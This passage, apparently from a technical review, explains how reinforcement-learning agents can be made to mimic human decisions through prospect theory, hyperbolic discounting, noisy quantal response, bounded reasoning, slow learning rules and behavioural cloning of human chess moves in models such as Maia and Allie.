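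Coletta and colleagues tested the theory's predictions with a simple bet. Two people have bet $5 against each other, and before the loser pays, either can propose a second $5 bet that favours the first winner. Suppose the winner has a 60 per cent chance of winning again. The winner can keep $5 or take a 60 per cent chance of $10, which is worth $6 on average. The loser can pay $5 or take a 60 per cent chance of owing $10, an average loss of $6. Someone who maximises average money would accept as the winner and refuse as the loser. Prospect theory predicts the reverse, as these figures show (calculated before rounding):

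| Player | Value without the second bet | Weight on the $10 outcome | Value with the second bet | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 4.12 | 0.474 | 3.59 | decline |
| Loser | −9.27 | 0.518 | −8.84 | accept |

On the same assumptions, the winner would accept only if the chance were at least about 71 per cent, while the loser would accept a chance as low as about 36 per cent. Someone maximising average money would have a threshold of 50 per cent in both roles.

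The distorted probabilities are essential. Suppose a Q-learner receives v(x) as its reward instead of money. It learns by averaging over the outcomes it experiences, and the $10 outcome occurs 60 per cent of the time, so it values the winner's bet at 0.6 × 7.59 = 4.55 and accepts. It values the loser's bet at −10.24 and refuses. An agent rewarded in money would make the same two choices. Coletta and colleagues avoided this problem by building the distorted weights into their agent's reward, which is possible when the designer already knows the probabilities.

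The choice also depends on the reference point, which the rules of the game do not specify. If the loser already regards the first $5 as gone, the second bet becomes a 40 per cent chance of gaining $5 and a 60 per cent chance of losing $5. The bet is then worth −3.28, against 0 for refusing, so the loser refuses even though the money at stake is the same.

### Why distorted probabilities break the recursion

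The Bellman equation handles chance one step at a time. An agent that must win two fair coin tosses to get a prize multiplies by a half at each toss, which gives the correct overall chance of a quarter. The weights from the weighting function do not multiply in this way. For gains, a probability of a half has a weight of 0.42, and 0.42 × 0.42 is about 0.18, but a probability of a quarter has a weight of 0.29. Working backwards one toss at a time therefore gives a different answer from weighting the probabilities of the final outcomes.

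The gap can lead a player to abandon a plan, much as the student did. Suppose a player must first win a coin toss and can then choose between a certain $4 and a second toss for $10. Before the first toss, the player values a 50 per cent chance of $4 at 1.42 and a 25 per cent chance of $10 at 2.21, and so plans to gamble. If the player wins the first toss and looks at the choice afresh, the $4 is worth 3.39 and the gamble only 3.19, so the player takes the $4. An agent that maximises average money prefers the gamble both times.

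Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, describe two further complications when an agent applies the theory to its total reward over an episode. The best policy may have to choose at random, whereas a standard problem of this kind always has a best policy without random choices. The best policy may also depend on what the agent has already earned, as in the double-or-nothing bet, where being $5 up or $5 down changes the choice. Lepel and Barakat prove that the current state, the time and the running total are enough for the agent to choose well, so it does not need to remember its whole history.

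### What a Markov reward cannot express

A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state. Two theorems show limits to what such rewards can do. These theorems concern more demanding tasks, so they do not contradict the earlier result that every fixed policy with one action per state is optimal under some reward.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of possible sequences of states and actions. For each kind, they proved that in at least one environment there is a task that no Markov reward can express. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if all of them earn the maximum from the starting state and every other policy earns less. The theorem assumes a finite environment, deterministic policies and ordinary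 exponential discounting.

One of their examples has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable only if it uses each action in exactly one state. If both acceptable policies are optimal, both actions must be optimal in both states. The policies that use the same action in both states are then optimal too, although the task rules them out. The same problem arises if an agent in a grid may go in any direction as long as it never turns.

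Abel and colleagues also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. When they ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, nearly every setting they tried included some sets that no reward could express.

The theorem most relevant to risk comes from *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). It applies when the discount factor is at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all possible infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order by total discounted reward, then one total is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. No Markov reward can therefore make an agent's total equal to a curved function of its original total, such as a logarithm. Economists use such functions to model risk aversion. Prospect theory's value function is also curved, so the theorem rules out applying it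 to the total too.

The theorem covers every sequence one could write down, including those that a particular environment makes impossible. Skalse and Abate point out that in a tree-shaped environment, where no two paths meet, a designer could choose rewards that transform the total in any way. But the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and the rewards would no longer work if it changed. Skalse and Abate are also unsure whether the limit of 0.5 is necessary.

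Neither theorem rules out a reward that produces the naive student's actions. Waiting three days and then writing is a single fixed policy, so a suitable reward exists. But an agent trained on that reward with exponential discounting would have planned from the start to finish on day 4.

### Repairs that keep the original plan

Fedus and colleagues found a way to use hyperbolic discounting without giving up Q-learning. Averaging γᵗ over every discount factor between 0 and 1 gives exactly the hyperbolic weight with k = 1:

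∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1 / (1 + t)

Changing k changes only how the discount factors are weighted. The agent uses one shared neural network to learn a separate set of values for each of many discount factors, and acts on the weighted sum. It therefore has more values to learn, and using a finite number of factors introduces some error.

The same mathematics may explain hyperbolic discounting. If a reward has a known, constant risk of disappearing each day, exponential discounting is correct. If the risk is constant but unknown, hyperbolic discounting can be correct, because each day the reward survives suggests that the risk is low. This explains why someone might take $1 million now rather than wait a day for more, yet plan to wait from day 365 to day 366. It does not explain why they would then take the $1 million on day 365, since a year in which the reward survived should make waiting seem safer.

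Fedus and colleagues first tested the method on a choice between paths, where longer paths had larger rewards but a greater chance that the agent would never reach them. The hyperbolic agent estimated the value of each path far more accurately than agents with a single discount factor, but it made only one decision per episode, so it could not break a plan. The method also beat a strong standard agent on 14 of 19 Atari video games. An agent that learned the same values but acted on ordinary exponential ones did about as well, so the benefit came from learning over several time scales rather than from choosing hyperbolically.

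Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, object that this agent's policy does not depend on how much time has passed. They derive a continuous-time version of the Bellman equation for any discount function, in which the value of a state also depends on the time since the start, and use a neural network to solve it. They also fit discount functions to observed decisions. However, the total discounted reward over an unlimited future can be infinite. This happens with the plain hyperbolic formula when rewards always stay above some positive amount.

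In discrete time, the corresponding change is to replace the fixed discount factor with one that depends on elapsed time. For hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, this factor is 1/2 for the first step and rises to 10/11 by the tenth. By day 365 it is close to 1, so an agent that planned at the start to wait until day 366 for the $1.10 still waits, whereas a person who measures delay from the present takes the dollar. The agent has pre-committed, meaning that it keeps judging its options by the preferences it had when it made its plan. In the report problem with β = 0.4, a pre-committed student writes on day 2, as planned on day 1. The sophisticated student happens to do the same, but with β = 0.2 the sophisticated student writes on day 1 and the pre-committed one still writes on day 2.

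*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) extended pre-commitment to agents that also care about risk. Its agent keeps track of elapsed time and accumulated reward, and learns the whole distribution of future rewards instead of only the average. Delay and risk interacted in a small grid world, where switching from exponential to hyperbolic discounting made a risk-indifferent agent choose a nearer target but made risk-averse agents choose more distant, safer ones. A version with hyperbolic discounting scored higher than the approach of Fedus and colleagues on 39 of 50 Atari games, with a median improvement of 18 per cent.

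Moghimi and colleagues say their method captures human-like preference reversals, and an investing agent did fund an early goal more often under hyperbolic discounting when the later goal was worth twice as much. But the method's agents keep their first plan, which makes them better at Atari but worse as models of someone who gives in to temptation. The method's risk-averse objectives also would not reproduce the loser's bet, which has a worse average outcome than paying the $5 and is riskier.

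A pre-committed algorithm could still imitate a naive person. *Periodic portfolio selection with quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2024) defines a naive agent as one that solves the pre-commitment problem again at the start of every period. In the report problem, this agent makes a new plan each morning and carries out only its first step, which leads to day 4. The inconsistency arises because the agent measures delays from the current day each time it plans, so a modeller who wants to reproduce the inconsistency has to keep this resetting, which Moghimi and colleagues removed.

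Changing the Bellman equation has a different limitation. In *General non-linear Bellman equations*, van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019) let a state's value be any chosen function of the next reward and the next state's value. They proved that, when an episode has a single reward at the end, exponential discounting of a suitably transformed reward can match every hyperbolic choice between that delayed reward and a fixed immediate one. The match fails when rewards are frequent or uncertain. It also fails for reversals between two delayed rewards, because an extra day of delay multiplies both transformed values by the same factor. More generally, delaying two single rewards equally cannot reverse their order if a higher value tomorrow always means a higher value today.

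*Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth, Jie and colleagues, 2015) handled distorted probabilities by dropping the recursion and estimating the distribution of total rewards from samples. Its method improves a policy by making small random changes and comparing the results, which becomes slow when the policy has many parameters. Lepel and Barakat adapted a more efficient approach, the policy gradient, in which an agent plays whole episodes and makes the actions from successful ones more likely. They replaced each episode's total reward with a score that depends on both the total and its rank in a sorted batch of episodes.

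The method is guaranteed only to approach a policy that small changes can't improve, which may not be the best one. The designer has to supply the value and weighting functions, and the usual weighting functions need smoothing near 0 and 1 to meet the assumptions of the proof. Because the agent judges whole episodes from the beginning, it too keeps its original plan. In the two-toss game it would gamble for the $10, whereas a person with the same weights who reconsidered the choice would take the $4.

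### Learning to anticipate a later change of mind

Modelling a sophisticated person requires a different solution. Following Strotz, economists treat the person on each day as a separate player and look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium among these players. Coletta and colleagues say it is unclear how to modify standard algorithms to produce quasi-hyperbolic behaviour. But working backwards is enough for a problem with a known last day, as it was for the report, as long as the program stores what each later player will do and values the result using today's preferences.

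Without a last day, there is no final decision to work backwards from. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, note that an equilibrium without randomness may not exist even when there are only finitely many states. They prove that equilibria with random choices exist under fairly general conditions, by adding a bonus for randomness and letting it shrink to zero. They also study an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the policy to the values it produces. With strong enough discounting, the algorithm converges quickly, but in a two-state example with weak discounting it ends up alternating between two policies indefinitely, even though there is only one equilibrium.

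Cao and Wang observe that existing reinforcement-learning methods for hyperbolic discounting mainly compute pre-committed plans. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) reports that there has been very little progress on learning the equilibrium instead in continuous time.

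## Can noise, shallow reasoning or unfinished learning produce human-like play?

Fairness terms, hyperbolic discounting and prospect theory all change what an agent maximises. A modeller can also keep the game's payoffs as the reward and make the agent worse at maximising them, by adding random errors, limiting how far it reasons or slowing its learning.

### Noise in one player's choices

Modellers usually add errors with the Boltzmann rule, which economists call the logit rule. If option a has an expected payoff of Q(a), the agent picks it with probability

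P(a) = exp(λQ(a)) / Σₐ′ exp(λQ(a′))

The sum runs over all the options, and λ is the precision. At λ = 0 the agent picks at random, and as λ grows it comes closer to always picking the best option. With two options, the choice probabilities depend only on λ and the difference between the payoffs. The agent makes costlier errors less often, as quantal response requires. At λ = 1, it picks an option worth $1 more than the alternative 73 per cent of the time, and an option worth $3 more 95 per cent.

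For one player alone, this noise makes the best choice less likely but never makes another choice more likely than the best one. In the ultimatum game, a responder who wants only money accepts $2 98 per cent of the time at λ = 2, 73 per cent at λ = 0.5 and 50 per cent at λ = 0, so no value of the precision λ produces the majority refusals seen in people.

Noise is more useful alongside a fairness term. With an envy weight of 0.5, an offer of $2 out of $10 is worth −1 to an agent and an offer of $3 is worth 1, so an agent without noise always refuses the first and accepts the second. With noise at λ = 1, it refuses $2 offers 73 per cent of the time and $3 offers 27 per cent of the time, so refusals fall more gradually as offers rise, as they do in human data. A population with mixed envy weights gives a similar average, but each member responds to the same offer the same way every time. Repeating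 offers to the same people would help distinguish the two explanations.

### When both players make errors

In a game, one player's errors change what the other should do. The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey accounted for this in 1995 with quantal response equilibrium, in which each player correctly expects how often the other will pick each action, errors included, and responds noisily.

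Asymmetric matching pennies shows how this produces a systematic deviation. Two players each choose heads or tails. The row player earns 9 if both choose heads and 1 if both choose tails, while the column player earns 1 if the choices differ. All other payoffs are zero. In the Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses heads half the time, because any other frequency would give the column player a reason to favour one side. The column player chooses heads a tenth of the time, which makes heads and tails equally good for the row player (9 × 0.1 = 1 × 0.9). Oddly, the row player would still choose heads half the time if the payoff of 9 were 1.

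Let p be the row player's probability of heads and q the column player's. With the Boltzmann rule, a quantal response equilibrium has to satisfy both of these equations:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(10q − 1)))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(1 − 2p)))

In the solution at λ = 1, the row player chooses heads with probability of about 0.89 and the column player with probability of about 0.31. The column player would do better by always choosing tails, but loses little by sometimes choosing heads. The row player favours heads to benefit from these errors, earning 9 whenever both players choose heads.

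Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, list the results of six sessions of this game, each with 12 people and with payoffs of 90 and 10 cents. Averaged over the sessions, row players chose heads 64 per cent of the time and column players 23 per cent. Solving the equations at several precisions, with 10 cents as the unit, gives:

| | Row player chooses heads | Column player chooses heads |
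|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (random choice) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| λ = 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| λ = 1 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| λ = 2 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| λ = 7.5 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| People | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Noise moves both players in the right direction from the Nash equilibrium, but no single precision matches both. At the precision that roughly fits the column player, the predicted row player chooses heads far too often. Goeree and colleagues found the same overshoot in related games and explained it by risk aversion. They replaced a payoff of x with x^(1−r) and estimated r at 0.42 to 0.44 in three sets of experiments. With r = 0.43, the payoff of 9 is worth only 3.5 times as much as the payoff of 1. At λ = 4, the equations give 0.64 for the row player and 0.25 for the column player, close to what people did. Risk aversion without noise would leave the row player at 0.50.

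The modeller also has to add the noise while the agents are learning. Suppose two agents first learn the Nash equilibrium, and the modeller then applies the Boltzmann rule to their learned values. At that equilibrium, heads and tails are worth the same to each player, so the rule makes both choose heads half the time. To reach the quantal response equilibrium, each agent has to learn its values while its partner is already making errors.

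Estimating the precision from data can be difficult. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, reanalysed an experiment with a prize of 4 instead of 9, for which the Nash frequencies of heads are 0.5 and 0.2. Row players chose heads 53, 57 and 61 per cent of the time in three successive blocks of 16 rounds, then 46 per cent in the last four rounds. For those last rounds, one standard method gave a precision of zero and another gave a precision so high that it amounted to Nash play. Turocy also simulated 100 data sets of 50 plays each with a true precision of 1.5. The better method's estimates were right on average but ranged from 0 to 5.2.

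### Errors that build on each other

Noise can also move play far from equilibrium. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe an experiment in which two sellers chose prices between 60 and 160. The cheaper seller sold one unit, while the other had to match the lower price and sold only a fraction of a unit. Each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is a price of 60, whatever the fraction. People charged just under 70 on average when the fraction was 0.2, but 121 when it was 0.8.

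Quantal response equilibrium predicts average prices of 78 and 128, using a precision parameter estimated in a different experiment. When losing the price contest costs little, sellers often fail to undercut each other. Their higher prices make it worthwhile for others to charge more, which raises prices again.

The same reasoning applies to games with several stages. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass. The first player can take 40 cents and leave 10 for the other. Each pass doubles both amounts and offers the larger one to the other player. If the players pass at all four decisions, the first gets $6.40 and the second $1.60. By backward induction, the first player should end the game at once. In McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment, only 7 per cent did so. The rates at the second, third and fourth decisions were 38, 64 and 75 per cent.

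Goeree and colleagues solved this game backwards with a version of the noisy choice rule based on ratios of payoffs. At the last decision, the second player can take $3.20 or pass and receive $1.60, and in the model takes the money only 69 per cent of the time. One step earlier, the first player can therefore expect about $2.50 from passing, compared with $1.60 from taking. The calculation is like the Bellman equation, except that it averages over noisy future choices instead of assuming the best ones. The fitted rates of taking are 16, 27, 37 and 69 per cent over successive decisions. They rise as the human rates do, but are much too low in the middle of the game.

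### Can random errors explain anything?

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2007) that a modeller with enough freedom to choose the errors can make quantal response equilibrium fit any pattern of play in any game with finitely many actions, provided every action has some chance of being chosen. Suppose one option pays 1 and another pays 2. A player misjudges the first option by +2 nine times in ten and by −18 the rest of the time, and always judges the second correctly. The player then chooses the worse option 90 per cent of the time, even though the errors for each option average zero.

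Haile and colleagues argued that a good fit is informative only if the assumptions about errors could have produced a bad one, not that the equilibrium concept was wrong. Goeree and colleagues reply that applications almost always assume errors drawn independently from the same distribution for every option. An error is then as likely to favour one option as another, so the model never predicts that the worse of two options will be chosen more than half the time. Using the same precision for several versions of a game restricts the predictions further. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) puts such restrictions directly on the choice probabilities, which must rise with an option's payoff and be higher for better options than for worse ones.

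The restrictions are stronger in some games than in others. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, these models can fit any cooperation rate below one half. But in another matching game, Goeree and colleagues gave each player a safe action paying 200 or 160 cents and a risky one paying 370 or 10. They proved that with standard errors and no risk aversion, the column player must choose the risky action at least half the time. Column players chose it 35 per cent of the time, and less than half the time in all six sessions, so noise alone did not explain their choices.

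### Stopping after a few steps of reasoning

In level-k models, players still maximise their payoffs, but the models change what players believe about each other. A level-0 player follows a naive rule, a level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best response to level 1, and so on. In the two-thirds beauty contest, level-0 players guess 50 on average, so level-1 players guess 33 and level-2 players guess 22. Both guesses were common among Nagel's players. The winning number was about 25, so a level-2 player would have come closer than someone who reasoned further.

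A level-2 player implausibly assumes that everyone else is at level 1. In the cognitive hierarchy model, each player instead expects a mixture of all the lower levels. If a level-2 player thinks that 40 per cent of the others are at level 0 and 60 per cent at level 1, they expect an average of 40 and guess two-thirds of that, about 27. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) credits the model to Colin Camerer and colleagues.

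Ordinary reinforcement learning can build such players. A modeller trains one agent against a partner that acts at random, freezes that agent, trains a second agent against it, and stops there. Each agent still maximises its own payoffs and is limited only by the partner it trained with.

Level-k offers another explanation for matching pennies. If the column player chooses at random, the row player should choose heads for the prize of 9, and a column player who expects this should choose tails. Groups of mostly low-level players would therefore lean towards heads as row players and tails as column players, as people do. The average frequencies alone cannot show whether players are making errors or reasoning only a step or two.

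Shallow reasoning cannot explain refusals in the ultimatum game. The responder moves last and doesn't need to predict anyone's behaviour, so any money-maximising responder above level 0 accepts an offer of $2.

### Limits on search

People also differ in how far they search through their own possible moves. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, point out that the Boltzmann rule ignores how hard an option is to find. Someone may walk to the better of two exits in a maze where the route to it is easy to see, but settle for the worse exit in a maze where finding that route takes more search. If the better route is equally long in both mazes, the Boltzmann rule predicts the same behaviour in each.

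Their alternative estimates how long a person searches before acting. It uses algorithms that can stop at any time and still give an answer. The modeller runs the search once, records the answer at every stopping point, and finds the mixture of stopping points that best explains a group's choices.

Jacob and colleagues first tried this on five simulated maze-walkers that looked 1 to 20 steps ahead. Their method predicted 44 per cent of moves, against 20 per cent for the Boltzmann rule. But they had generated the data with their own model of search, so the result shows only that the method can recover search limits when they exist.

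The gains on human data were much smaller. In chess, the method predicted 44.2 per cent of moves when players were grouped by rating. An existing method that adjusted how much the search relied on typical human moves predicted 43.8 per cent, and a network that imitated human moves without searching predicted 42.1 per cent. In a game where one person describes a colour for another to pick out, the method was 0.1 percentage points better than a Boltzmann model when players were grouped by skill, and 0.8 points worse when rounds were grouped by difficulty.

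The estimated search lengths are easier to interpret than a precision. They rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per game. MIT News' *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior* traces the idea to earlier chess studies, in which players spent less time on simple moves and stronger players planned longer in difficult matches.

### Limits on memory

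*Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games* (Liu and Halpern, 2023) restricts memory instead. In its game, a poacher and a ranger each choose one of several sites. The poacher loses a point if they meet, and otherwise gains a point if a rhino is there. Suppose the chances of finding a rhino at four sites are 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent. In the Nash equilibrium, the ranger guards the richest site most, so the poacher visits it least. The poacher visits the sites about 31, 26, 23 and 20 per cent of the time, from poorest to richest.

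People often use probability matching, visiting each site in proportion to the chance of a rhino there. In this example they would visit the sites 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the time, the reverse of the equilibrium order.

Liu and Halpern's simulated players kept a limited record of where the opponent had been and chose the best response to it. When the record held 1,000 observations, play came close to the Nash equilibrium. When it held only 10, the poacher came much closer to probability matching, although it still chose the best response to its record. A short record fluctuates, so sites often look less guarded than they are. When several look safe at once, the poacher picks the one with the best chance of a rhino.

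Liu and Halpern then had 94 people play the poacher for two games of 100 rounds each, with a bonus of 10 cents a point. Most players matched probabilities. The simulated poacher that fitted them best could store only two observations and gave extra weight to being caught. Another group played more strategically and resembled a simulated poacher that could store 10. They set aside a third group, who visited all sites equally or stuck to one, because they suspected these players just wanted to finish.

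The simulated poacher that best fitted the probability matchers visited the sites about as often as people did, but in a very different order. People returned to the same site 35 per cent of the time after being caught, 38 per cent after finding nothing and 49 per cent after catching a rhino. The simulated poacher returned 0, 74 and 87 per cent of the time.

A short memory may not be a handicap. Simulated poachers that had short memories and gave extra weight to being caught did extremely well against rangers that adapted to them, partly because the poachers moved on sooner.

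### Judging a game before playing it

Shallow search is particularly good at explaining how people think about unfamiliar games. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, created 121 two-player board games by varying the board and rules of games like tic-tac-toe. In one experiment, 238 people read the rules and, without playing, estimated how likely each game was to end in a draw or a win for the first player.

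The model that best explained people's answers looks one move ahead, checks whether the move helps its own side or blocks the opponent, and chooses with some randomness. It plays a game against itself about six times and uses the results to estimate the outcome. Its estimates explained 81 per cent of the variation in people's average judgements, about as much as the noise in the data allowed. A model that looked about five moves ahead explained 65 per cent, and one that played at random explained 47 per cent.

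The one-move model's score fell to 53 per cent when it chose without randomness, so in this task shallow search needed noise as well. People's judgements were also fairly close to the estimated results of perfect play, which explained 62 per cent of the variation in those judgements across the 78 games for which Collins and colleagues could make an estimate. The model also broadly captured the moves of first-time players, but both findings concern beginners, and experts search deeper.

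### Learning that has not finished

The Q-learner that responded to ultimatum offers soon accepted every positive amount. Another kind of reinforcement learning is much slower to do so, and its play looks more human. In the simplest version of a rule that the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev published in 1995, each action has a propensity, q(a). After choosing an action, the player adds the payoff to that action's propensity and leaves the others alone:

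q(a) ← q(a) + payoff

The probability of choosing the action next time is its share of the total:

P(a) = q(a) / Σₐ′ q(a′)

Suppose a responder offered $1 out of $10 starts with a propensity of 3 for accepting and 7 for refusing, so they accept 30 per cent of the time. Accepting once raises the propensity to accept to 4 and the chance of accepting to 36 per cent, while refusing changes neither propensity. The Q-learner, by contrast, preferred accepting $1 after a single success.

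The proposer learns faster than the responder because its payoffs are larger. Suppose a proposer starts with a propensity of 10 for offering $1 and 10 for offering $5, and responders always accept $5. One $5 offer adds 5 to its propensity and raises its probability from 50 to 60 per cent. A $1 offer adds 9 if the responder accepts, but only 2.7 on average while responders reject 70 per cent of such offers. Offering $1 becomes the better choice once responders accept it more than 56 per cent of the time. The responder has to accept $1 six times to reach that rate, which takes about 15 such offers on average.

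Meanwhile the proposer is moving towards $5, so low offers become rarer and the responder gets less practice at accepting them. Both players also learn more slowly over time, because each new payoff is added to a larger total. Fair offers can therefore last a very long time, even though both players respond only to money.

Roth and Erev found this in simulations of the ultimatum game. In a market game where several buyers competed for one object, the same rule moved quickly to the equilibrium. People show the same contrast between the two games.

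The explanation depends on where the players start. If responders began by accepting $1 half the time, the proposer would average $4.50 from offering $1, against $5 from a fair offer that everyone accepts. With a slightly higher acceptance rate, offering $1 would earn more. The rule explains why refusals and fair offers persist, but only if responders are reluctant to accept $1 from the start. It cannot explain why a person refuses the first time they play.

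### How well does simple reinforcement learning describe people?

In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues tested simple reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, with 862 people and more than 600,000 choices. Participants chose repeatedly among four options, each worth 1 to 100 points, and the values drifted over time. The researchers fitted each model to some participants and used it to predict the choices of others.

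The best simple model was a Q-learner with the Boltzmann rule, gradual forgetting and a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous choice. It predicted 60.6 per cent of choices, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Replacing its update formulas with neural networks, which could learn almost any formula from the data, raised this only to 60.8 per cent. The problem was therefore the assumption that people reduce their experience of each option to one running value, rather than the particular formula used to update it.

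Letting the model take account of the options the person had not chosen raised the figure to 65.4 per cent. A version with a separate memory of past rewards and actions reached 68.3 per cent, the same as a general-purpose neural network with far fewer built-in assumptions.

The simple model missed some obvious patterns in people's choices. When people had chosen an option twice in a row, they were more likely to choose it again if its reward had just gone up, as though they expected the rise to continue. The simple model instead preferred options whose rewards had just fallen, because for a given latest reward, a higher earlier reward raises the running average. People also chose the same option about seven times in a row on average, and sometimes tried all four in turn. Only the version with a separate memory came close to reproducing both habits.

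The Roth-Erev rule also keeps one running number per action, so these results are evidence against it as a description of how people learn from one choice to the next. It may still describe slow changes across a group, which is how Roth and Erev used it. The new task had no other players, and participants received a flat hourly rate regardless of their points. Eckstein and colleagues add that some of the network's advantage may come from recognising differences between people rather than describing how each person learns.

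Eckstein and colleagues used imitation learning, training the models in this study to reproduce recorded human choices rather than to earn points.

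## How well does imitation of recorded human play work?

Imitation learning trains a policy on demonstrations, which are recorded pairs of a situation and the action someone took in it, such as a chess position and the move played. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to predict the action from the situation.

### Learning from records

If sᵢ is the situation in demonstration i and aᵢ is the action, training adjusts the policy π to maximise the log-likelihood of the data:

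Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Imitation trains the policy to maximise the sum of the log probabilities it gives to the recorded actions. Suppose ten people are offered $2 out of $10 and seven refuse. If the policy refuses with probability p, the sum is 7 log p + 3 log(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.7. The policy therefore learns to refuse seven times in ten, a mixture that no reward could make the only optimal policy.

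The formula contains no reward, discount factor or weighting function, so the modeller need not know whether the seven people refused out of envy, by mistake or in the hope of a better offer next time. But the cloned policy does not distinguish between these explanations, so it cannot be used to predict what would happen if the stakes rose or someone explained the rules again.

Demonstrations also cover only the situations that people reached. In a long game, a clone's own moves help determine what it faces next, so one odd move can lead to a position that is rare in the data. There the clone is more likely to go wrong again and move still further from human play. A clone that departs from human play at 1 per cent of steps in a 50-step game would make half an error per game on average if it always recovered at once, but about 11 if every choice after the first departure were also wrong. Tests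 on recorded games can miss this problem, because every test position comes from a game between people.

Recorded play can have gaps even in a one-shot game. Proposers in the ultimatum game are usually generous, so the records contain few responses to an offer of $1, which a clone paired with a stingy proposer would often face. Experimenters can fill this gap by asking responders in advance how they would answer every possible offer, but chess has too many positions for this method.

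### Why a weakened engine does not play like a weak person

Chess is the main test case for behavioural cloning because people have played more than a billion recorded games online, and a rating measures each player's strength. Someone rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three quarters of the time.

Chess sites usually create an easy computer opponent by limiting how far ahead a strong program searches. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested 15 such versions of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. They matched 33 to 41 per cent of human moves, and each predicted strong players' moves better than weak players'. The strongest versions were the best predictors for players at almost every level. Early training versions of Leela, an engine that learns by self-play, were no better at targeting a skill level, because each matched the moves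 of weak and strong players about equally often.

An engine and a person can win equally often while making different mistakes. An engine with a depth limit cannot search beyond a set number of moves, whereas a person may overlook a simple threat yet remember a long sequence from a familiar opening.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a neural network called Maia to predict human chess moves. They built nine versions, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, and trained each on 12 million games from the site Lichess. Each version best predicted the moves of players at or near its own level, with a peak accuracy of about 53 per cent. Maia was almost always better than the chess engine Leela at predicting serious mistakes.

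The original versions of Maia were trained separately for different rating levels, which made their predictions inconsistent. One version might predict that players would find the right move, the next that slightly better players would miss it, and the next that still better players would find it. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with one network that takes both players' ratings as input. The probability it assigned to the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27 per cent of sampled positions, compared with 1 per cent for the original versions.

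Allie, which Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats text as a sequence of words. It also predicts how long a person will think and when they will resign. Maia-3, from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), went back to representing the board, with a separate input for each of its 64 squares. All of these models have scores on the same 884,049 positions from fast games:

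| Model | Year | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Original Maia, nearest rating band | 2020 | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 2024 | 52.0% |
| Allie | 2024 | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 2024 | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 2026 | 57.1% |

The test may understate how well Maia-2 performs, because it was trained on slower games. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) presents a newer model that matched 57.9 per cent of human moves, compared with 57.5 per cent for Maia-3. Both were tested on games from May 2026, filtered much as in Maia-3's own evaluation.

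### What the remaining 43 per cent may be

Some of the missing accuracy is probably unattainable. If 60 per cent of players choose one move in a position and 40 per cent choose another, even a perfect model will correctly predict only 60 per cent of their choices. Monroe and colleagues suggest that weak play is simple but erratic, which may be why accuracy at low and intermediate levels seems to level off at around 50 per cent. They think strong play is more consistent but harder to model, and larger networks did help most with strong players.

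Many of the wrong predictions are also close to right. Carlson (2026) examined about 1.56 million moves by players rated above 2500 in *Matilda*. Players chose the move that a smaller version of Maia-3 ranked first in 62 per cent of cases, the move it ranked second in 18 per cent, and one of its top five in 95 per cent.

Other misses occur because the model lacks information that influenced the player, such as earlier moves, which can reveal a plan, a weakness or a habit. Tang and colleagues gave Maia-2 only the current position because they judged the effect of history on human choices to be small. A perfect player could also ignore history, since the position, with a few details such as castling rights and repetitions, determines which moves are legal from then on. When Monroe and colleagues added the seven previous positions to a small version of Maia-3, however, accuracy rose from 54.0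 to 55.4 per cent, with the largest gains for weaker players. Extending the history to 31 positions did not improve accuracy further. Another model, *Otter* (2026), scored 47.6 per cent with the position alone and 55.2 per cent in its full version, which includes both history and the clock.

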